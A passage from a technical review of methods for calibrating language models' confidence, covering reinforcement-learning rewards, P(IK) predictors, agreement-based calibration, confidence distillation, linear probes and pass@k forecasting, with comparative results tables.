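Two other methods use more of the trace than its final answer. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) object to matching confidence to correctness one response at a time. When they varied the weight of the squared error in RLCR, they could improve calibration or accuracy, but not consistently both.

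Their method, RLCM, compares partial traces instead:

1. Cut a trace at several points.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately several times, and record the share of correct answers.
3. Have a small network read the model's internal state at that point and estimate this share.
4. Reward the model for the difference between the network's average estimate at points where at least half the answers were correct and its average estimate at the other points.

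On five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM had an overall ECE of 0.091, compared with 0.130 for ordinary GRPO and 0.189 for RLCR. But the confidence scores for RLCM and GRPO come from the small network, while RLCR's are stated by the model itself, so the comparison with RLCR combines the effects of training and of how confidence was measured. The same kind of network gave an ECE of 0.101 on the original model before this training. On MATH-500, RLCM was underconfident, and its ECE of 0.133 was about twice RLCR's.

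In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) keep the RLCR reward but ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning, s, as well as in its answer, q. They subtract a penalty of λ₁(q − s)² if the answer is right and λ₂s² if it is wrong. They aim to discourage high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning.

With this penalty, the answer confidence that maximizes expected reward is below the true probability. For example, when λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and p = 0.5, the maximum is at q = 0.4 and s = 0.2. A downward bias can help a model that would otherwise be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and the largest gains were on those questions. For a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.28 with RLCR and 0.19 with RL-ARC. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, a separate classifier still ranked answers better than either method, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared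 with 0.60 for RL-ARC and 0.58 for RLCR.

### The cost in accuracy

The main disagreement is over how much accuracy RLCR loses. The table compares RLCR with training for correctness alone, using stated confidence in both cases.

| Source | Model and questions | Accuracy: correctness only → RLCR | ECE: correctness only → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
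| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.372 → 0.139 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.199 → 0.159 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1% → 55.3% | 0.182 → 0.075 |
| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT study | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.315 → 0.145 |
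| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |

RLCR improved calibration in every row, while its effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.1 percentage points to a loss of 7.4. Ma and colleagues emphasize a fall in accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME. That competition has only 30 problems, and in the same experiment RLCR was slightly more accurate than GRPO on MATH-500 and two other competition sets. Their choice of baseline also affects the comparison, because the GRPO model averaged 60.4% when they did not ask it for a confidence.

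The evidence also conflicts on whether separate rewards improve calibration. DCPO had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR in Ma and colleagues' own tests on mathematics, but a higher one on both mathematics and code in the CREDO experiments. In the CalibSFT study, DCPO was better calibrated than RLCR on mathematics and slightly worse on general questions. Its accuracy on mathematics was 64.7%, a little below RLCR's.

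*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a different formula to optimize accuracy and calibration together, and reports accuracy equal to or better than GRPO's on six benchmarks. The loss of accuracy in some RLCR experiments may therefore depend more on the starting model and training details than on an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and calibration.

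## Predicting a model's accuracy on a question without repeated sampling

A user who relies on vote shares must sample repeatedly for every new question. A developer can remove that need by sampling many responses to each question in a training set, recording how often they are right, and training a predictor to output that frequency in one pass. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) built such a predictor in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and called its output P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer.

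"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the training set got 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". An extra output layer converted the language model's internal state at the last token of the question into P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. Training minimized log loss, so the best output for this question was 20/30. On new questions from TriviaQA, the P(IK) of a 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated.

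P(IK) measures expected accuracy, which can differ from knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 can be right about three quarters of the time by picking numbers at random.

### Loss on a question and loss on a response

Let μ be the expected accuracy on a question, s the predictor's score, and c the correctness of one sampled response (1 or 0). Yang and colleagues prove that

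(s − μ)² = E[(s − c)²] − μ(1 − μ)

The left side is the loss of s as a forecast of expected accuracy. The first term on the right is its average loss against single responses, and the last term is the variance of correctness. The formula follows from writing s − c as (s − μ) + (μ − c), squaring it and averaging over responses. The cross term vanishes because c has mean μ.

For a question with an expected accuracy of 0.6, the variance is 0.24:

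| Score | Loss against expected accuracy | Average loss against single responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

A Brier score of 0.24 is the best that any prediction based only on the question could achieve here, because the remaining loss comes from the randomness of sampling. Always predicting 0.5 would score only slightly worse, at 0.25.

### Why one response per training question can be enough

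The variance term does not contain s, so the same score minimizes both losses. Training a predictor with squared error on single right-or-wrong outcomes therefore fits it to expected accuracy, even though each outcome is a very noisy measurement of that accuracy. The noise averages out across questions that the predictor represents similarly.

Spreading the responses over more questions is often better than repeating the same ones. Suppose a developer can afford B responses and samples k for each question. For a group of similar-looking questions, the squared error of the estimated average accuracy is

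(k·V + M) / B

where V is the variance of expected accuracy between the questions and M is the average of μ(1 − μ). This is lowest at k = 1. If V = 0.10, M = 0.14 and B = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.015 with one response to each of 1,000 questions, but 0.10 with 100 responses to each of ten.

The calculation assumes that new questions take no effort to obtain. When questions with known answers are scarce, it is worth sampling several responses to each, though the benefit soon levels off. Yang and colleagues trained predictors with ten responses per question instead of 100 and got nearly the same losses (0.0371 and 0.0377 for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K).

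### Learning from agreement when there are no answers

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel apply the same principle without an answer key. They sample two responses to each question and record only whether the final answers match. If the first response's final answer is *a*, the chance of a match is the marginal probability of *a* under the sampling settings. A single comparison is weak evidence about one question, but the match rate over many similar responses estimates the average marginal probability of their final answers.

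Their method has two stages:

1. Compute a score from a single response. This can be its average token probability, or the output of a logistic regression that reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and predicts whether a second answer will match.
2. On separate questions, fit a step function that never decreases and that maps each score to the observed match rate. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.

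The model then needs to generate only one response to each new question. Unlike P(IK), the predictor takes a finished response as input, so it estimates how often the model would give the same answer again. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset, with ECE and AUROC measured against correctness.

| Method | Responses per new question | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
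| The same, rescaled with matches | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Score learned from matches | 1 | 0.083 | 0.685 |
| Score learned from correct answers | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Vote share | 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |

The predictors trained on matches were as well calibrated as the vote share they approximate, but much worse at ranking answers. The learned score needed only 800 training responses. Much of what distinguishes a reliable answer from a lucky one evidently can't be recovered from a single response, at least by a simple regression.

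The price of training on agreement appears in a bound that Zollo and colleagues derive. For answers that receive confidence C,

|accuracy − C| ≤ |agreement − C| + |accuracy − agreement|

Training reduces only the first term on the right, however many questions it uses. In mathematics the second term was small, and training without the correct answers raised ECE only from 0.038 to 0.046. On science and trivia questions it raised ECE from 0.064 to 0.119. Even a perfect predictor of agreement would assign high confidence to a wrong answer when GPT-4.1's traces kept reaching it, as they did on some GPQA questions.

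Zollo and colleagues prove that the first term goes to zero for any score as the number of questions, n, grows. Their bound on it shrinks slowly, roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving the bound takes about 64 times as many questions. They acknowledge that the bound is not tight for the samples they used.

### Training the model to state the frequency

A predictor with its own output layer requires access to the model's internals. Several groups have instead fine-tuned the model to include a confidence estimate in its reply, where any user can read it. The estimate usually follows the answer, as in training with calibration rewards, but these methods train the model on fixed examples or with a differentiable loss.

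In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 responses per question and calculated the frequency of each answer. They then used questions with known answers to convert these frequencies into probabilities of being correct, again with isotonic regression. They sorted the probabilities into five levels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tuned the model on its own responses, each labelled with its level. The training data included at most one wrong answer per question, also labelled with its level.

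The table compares the result with a version of P(IK) and with a score based on grouping 20 sampled answers by meaning. The last column shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the researchers prompted the model for a confidence.

| Model and dataset | AUROC, fine-tuned | AUROC, P(IK) | AUROC, 20 samples | Accuracy, prompted → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 61.3% → 53.2% |
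| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.595 | 0.601 | 68.5% → 65.3% |
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.555 | 0.667 | 63.7% → 60.1% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.587 | 0.603 | 72.1% → 71.2% |

Training on wrong answers teaches a model when to express doubt, but also to give wrong answers. In a smaller model, raising the number of wrong answers per question from zero to three increased AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but reduced accuracy on MMLU from 52.9% to 44.7%. That is a large drop, although Hager and colleagues see no notable loss of accuracy.

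Converting frequencies to probabilities also raised the AUROC of Llama-3B on SocialIQA from 0.680 to 0.784. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two frequencies, so the improvement probably came from spreading the answers more usefully over the five levels.

The method worked less well when the model had already seen the calibration questions in training. A model's behaviour on familiar questions doesn't reliably show how often it errs on new ones. FLAN-T5 had been trained on the calibration questions, and its average token probability ranked answers better than the distilled confidence did (0.892 against 0.873).

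Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, dispense with frequencies and use one response per question. After the model has answered, they take its probability q_i for each confidence value i from 0 to N (usually 100) and minimize

Σ_i q_i · (c − i/N)²

This is the average squared error the model would have if it sampled its confidence. When the answer is right with probability η, the expected loss is Σ_i q_i (i/N − η)² + η(1 − η). The variance, η(1 − η), is again a constant, so the model minimizes the loss by putting all the probability on the value nearest to η.

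Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors. An earlier method, SaySelf, used 90,000 questions with 100 responses each. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral-8B. The drop was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.631 to 0.421.

Qwen's poor result may be due to confidence values that the model rarely states. The gradient of this loss has the same form as the one Wang and colleagues derived for reinforcement learning in their study of confidence priors, so a value that the model almost never states gains probability very slowly. Accounting for every confidence value at once removes the sampling noise, but rarely stated values still gain probability slowly.

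### A failed distillation and its repair

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested a similar idea on Gemma 3 4B after publishing the plan and success criteria. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence between 5% and 95%. Cacioli planned to keep only questions where the most frequent answer was correct, so that the model would not learn false answers.

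| | Before | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Answers with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

The filter caused the failure by removing 893 questions, most of which the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. Nearly every target in the remaining training set was 95%, so the easiest way to fit the data was to predict 95% every time.

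Removing the filter was unplanned, so the better result is exploratory. A control with randomly shuffled targets had an AUROC of 0.501, which shows that the model had learned from the targets and not just from the format. But the model used only two confidence values, 95% and 5%. Answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, giving an ECE of about 0.18. The two values follow from the training data, since the model had got 85% of the questions either always right or always wrong.

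Accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Wrong answers in the training data are unlikely to be the main reason, because accuracy fell by as much when the filter left only correct answers.

Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal and says the fine-tuned confidence recovers about three quarters of that signal. But the signal counts correct answers, so computing it requires knowing the correct answer. A *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, is a more useful comparison. Probes read at the last token of the answer reached an AUROC of up to 0.837 without changing the model or its accuracy.

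### Probes and stated confidence on seven datasets

Yang and colleagues compared methods that use only the question. They measured expected accuracy from 100 responses per question. Their probe averages the activations at the question's last token over all layers and applies one set of weights, which takes less compute than generating a single token. To get the model's stated confidence, they told it to reason about its uncertainty and then say how likely it was to answer correctly. The table gives each method's squared error against expected accuracy.

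| Dataset | Olmo-3-7B: stated | Olmo-3-7B: probe | Qwen3-8B: stated | Qwen3-8B: probe | gpt-oss-20b: stated | gpt-oss-20b: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.110 | 0.246 | 0.116 | 0.120 | 0.103 |
| SimpleQA | 0.274 | 0.013 | 0.467 | 0.031 | 0.189 | 0.026 |
| GSM8K | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| MATH-500 | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
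| AIME | 0.213 | 0.109 | 0.409 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.097 |
| MMLU | 0.156 | 0.100 | 0.126 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| GPQA | 0.267 | 0.107 | 0.272 | 0.157 | 0.107 | 0.146 |

On AIME, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence did worse than random numbers between 0 and 1, which scored 0.280. The probe did far better, at 0.058.

Random numbers are a weak baseline, though. Predicting the model's mean accuracy m for every question would give a loss of at most m(1 − m). Qwen3-8B was right 21% of the time on AIME, so this constant prediction would have a loss of at most 0.166, and the probe still does clearly better. On SimpleQA the model was right 3.1% of the time, so the constant prediction's loss would be at most 0.030, slightly lower than the probe's 0.031. On GPQA, where the probe had only 348 training questions, its scores for Qwen3-8B had a rank correlation of −0.01 with expected accuracy.

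For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence beat the probe on five of the seven datasets. After isotonic regression on the training questions, stated confidence was at least as good on all seven. It probably matters that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, while Olmo-3-7B was an instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-8B ran with its thinking mode off. When asked to reason about its chances, gpt-oss-20b could start to solve the problem before naming a number. Its stated confidence also takes hundreds of generated tokens, so it is no longer a prediction from the question alone.

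The probes also did fairly well compared with repeated sampling, with a lower loss than the vote share of 20 responses in 9 of the 21 combinations. However, the probes had the advantage of training on correct answers, while the vote share was not rescaled and is better suited to predicting whether the plurality answer is right.

### Forecasting the value of more samples

Expected accuracy shows how much further sampling would help. If each response is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k is right, known as *pass@k*, is

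1 − (1 − p)^k

Yang and colleagues used the probe's scores as p and compared the forecasts with the measured pass@k. They also tried setting p to the correctness of one sampled response, which is what a perfect response-level score would give. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with k = 64, the squared error was 0.013 for the probe and 0.154 for single-response correctness. If the one sampled response is wrong, p is 0, and the forecast is no chance of success however many samples are drawn.

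The probe was much less reliable on AIME. Its error for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.058 at k = 1 to 0.299 at k = 64, and for k up to 16, the correctness of a single response was a better forecast. The formula magnifies small errors on hard questions. With p = 0.01, at least one of 64 samples is correct 47% of the time, but with p = 0.05 this rises to 96%. A four-point error in the probe's estimate of p, which is good by ordinary standards, can therefore become an error of almost 50 points at k = 64.

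A system can use the same formula to divide a fixed number of samples among questions. After k samples, one more raises the chance of solving a question by p(1 − p)^k. The system gives each sample to the question with the largest gain. With four samples and three questions at p = 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01, it gives one sample to the easy question, three to the middle one and none to the hardest.

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, using this rule with the probe's scores solved more problems than dividing the budget equally at every budget tested, and using it with stated confidence worked about as well as using the probe. The rule assumes that there is a way to recognize a correct response among several. A score that requires a finished response is of little use here, because generating that response uses part of the budget.

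### How accuracy can be predictable when the answer is not

These results seem to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation that calibration is poor after reasoning because a model can't predict its final answer to a hard problem. The adapters they trained to predict answer distributions did badly when the model reasoned, yet a probe on the question can predict how often the answer will be right.

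Difficulty is arguably easier to predict than the answer. A model that gets 95% of steps right would solve about 60% of ten-step problems but only about 36% of 20-step problems, and someone could estimate the number of steps from the question without knowing the answer. Expected accuracy is also a single number, whereas an answer distribution on AIME covers a thousand possible answers.

The probe results fit this reply. For Qwen3-8B, the rank correlation between the probe's score and expected accuracy was 0.71 on MATH-500, 0.57 on AIME and 0.64 on TriviaQA. If probes worked by finding an answer already present in the model's internal state, they should do better on trivia, which a model can recall at once, than on competition mathematics. The P(IK) results also fit. After training on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction and programming, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.752 on GSM8K, although its training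 included no GSM8K questions and the model reasoned before each answer.

If the signal is the question's difficulty, other models should be able to detect it. Zollo and colleagues replaced the reasoning model's internal state with a representation of the question and response computed by Gemma-3-4B, and the AUROC hardly changed (0.705 against 0.708). Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to rate GPT-4o's answers. The ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 over five datasets, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's stated confidence. But both outside models also read the response, which can contain hesitation or a visible mistake.

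Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. They fine-tuned models to predict features of their own replies to a prompt, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without reasoning first. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had been trained on the same facts about Llama. But this advantage was on short replies that a model could compute at once. The models struggled to predict features of long outputs, such as a story, and a model would need to do this to anticipate its own reasoning trace.

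The reply is therefore plausible but not proved. A direct test would compare a probe with human ratings of difficulty, or with a probe on a different model, using the question alone, but Yang and colleagues made neither comparison.

Accuracy can also depend on more than difficulty. On AIME, gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with expected accuracy, compared with 0.49 for the probe. If the model started working on the problems before stating its confidence, the difference roughly measures what cannot be predicted from the question alone.

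A good forecast of accuracy also does not remove the obstacle that Nakkiran and colleagues describe. Even if a model could correctly predict that it has a 60% chance of success, that prediction would not identify which answers it should give more or less often. Its reported confidence could be correct while its vote shares remained miscalibrated.

### New subjects

Predictors of accuracy often fail on questions unlike those they were trained on. The table gives the loss of Qwen3-8B's probes for different training sets (rows) and test sets (columns). Random predictions have a loss between 0.278 and 0.311.

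| Trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.127 | 0.108 |
| SimpleQA | 0.426 | 0.031 | 0.223 | 0.450 |
| MATH | 0.324 | 0.857 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| AIME | 0.221 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.058 |

The probe trained on MATH transferred well to AIME, but it gave nearly every SimpleQA question a score close to 1, when the model was right on 3% of them. The SimpleQA probe was trained on questions that the model almost always fails, yet it gave high scores to many AIME problems that the model could not solve. This follows from its loss of 0.450 on AIME, since predicting 0 for every problem would have given a loss of at most 0.21.

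Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar failures. When they trained only on trivia, P(IK) was uniformly low on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, with an AUROC of 0.606. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training set raised the AUROC to 0.853. The broader training set also improved AUROC and calibration on GSM8K, which it did not include, but P(IK) there went from underconfident to overconfident.

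Agreement needs no answer key, so it is easier to extend to a new subject, but it does not remove the problem. When Zollo and colleagues trained on one mathematics dataset and tested on the other, rescaled token probabilities had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw probabilities, while the learned score did slightly better, at 0.095. The learned score also transferred better between groups of languages, with an ECE of 0.076 against 0.135.

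### A model that has changed

Expected accuracy is specific to one model and one sampling procedure, so changing either can make a predictor out of date. Changing only the temperature does little harm. When Yang and colleagues lowered gpt-oss-20b's temperature from 1.0 to 0.25, its mean accuracy on TriviaQA went from 65.1% to 65.7%, and the probe's loss rose from 0.103 to 0.121.

Further training is a greater risk. Yaldiz and colleagues found that RLVR raised a small Qwen3 model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by about six points. If a predictor was calibrated before that training and its scores stayed the same, it would underestimate accuracy by that amount on average. Training can also change the activations that a probe's weights were fitted to. Yang and colleagues did not test a probe on a later version of the model it was fitted to.

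A model that predicts its own behaviour might adapt its predictions without retraining when its weights change, since the same weights produce both the behaviour and the prediction. Binder and colleagues found some evidence of this. They trained a model to predict its own replies, then fine-tuned it to behave differently without giving it any facts about the new behaviour, and its predictions followed the change. But this test also used short replies, so it is weak evidence about predicting accuracy after a long trace.

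Refitting the predictor is safer and need not require much sampling. ConfTuner uses one response to each of 2,000 questions, which is as many responses as taking a 40-response vote on each of 50 questions.
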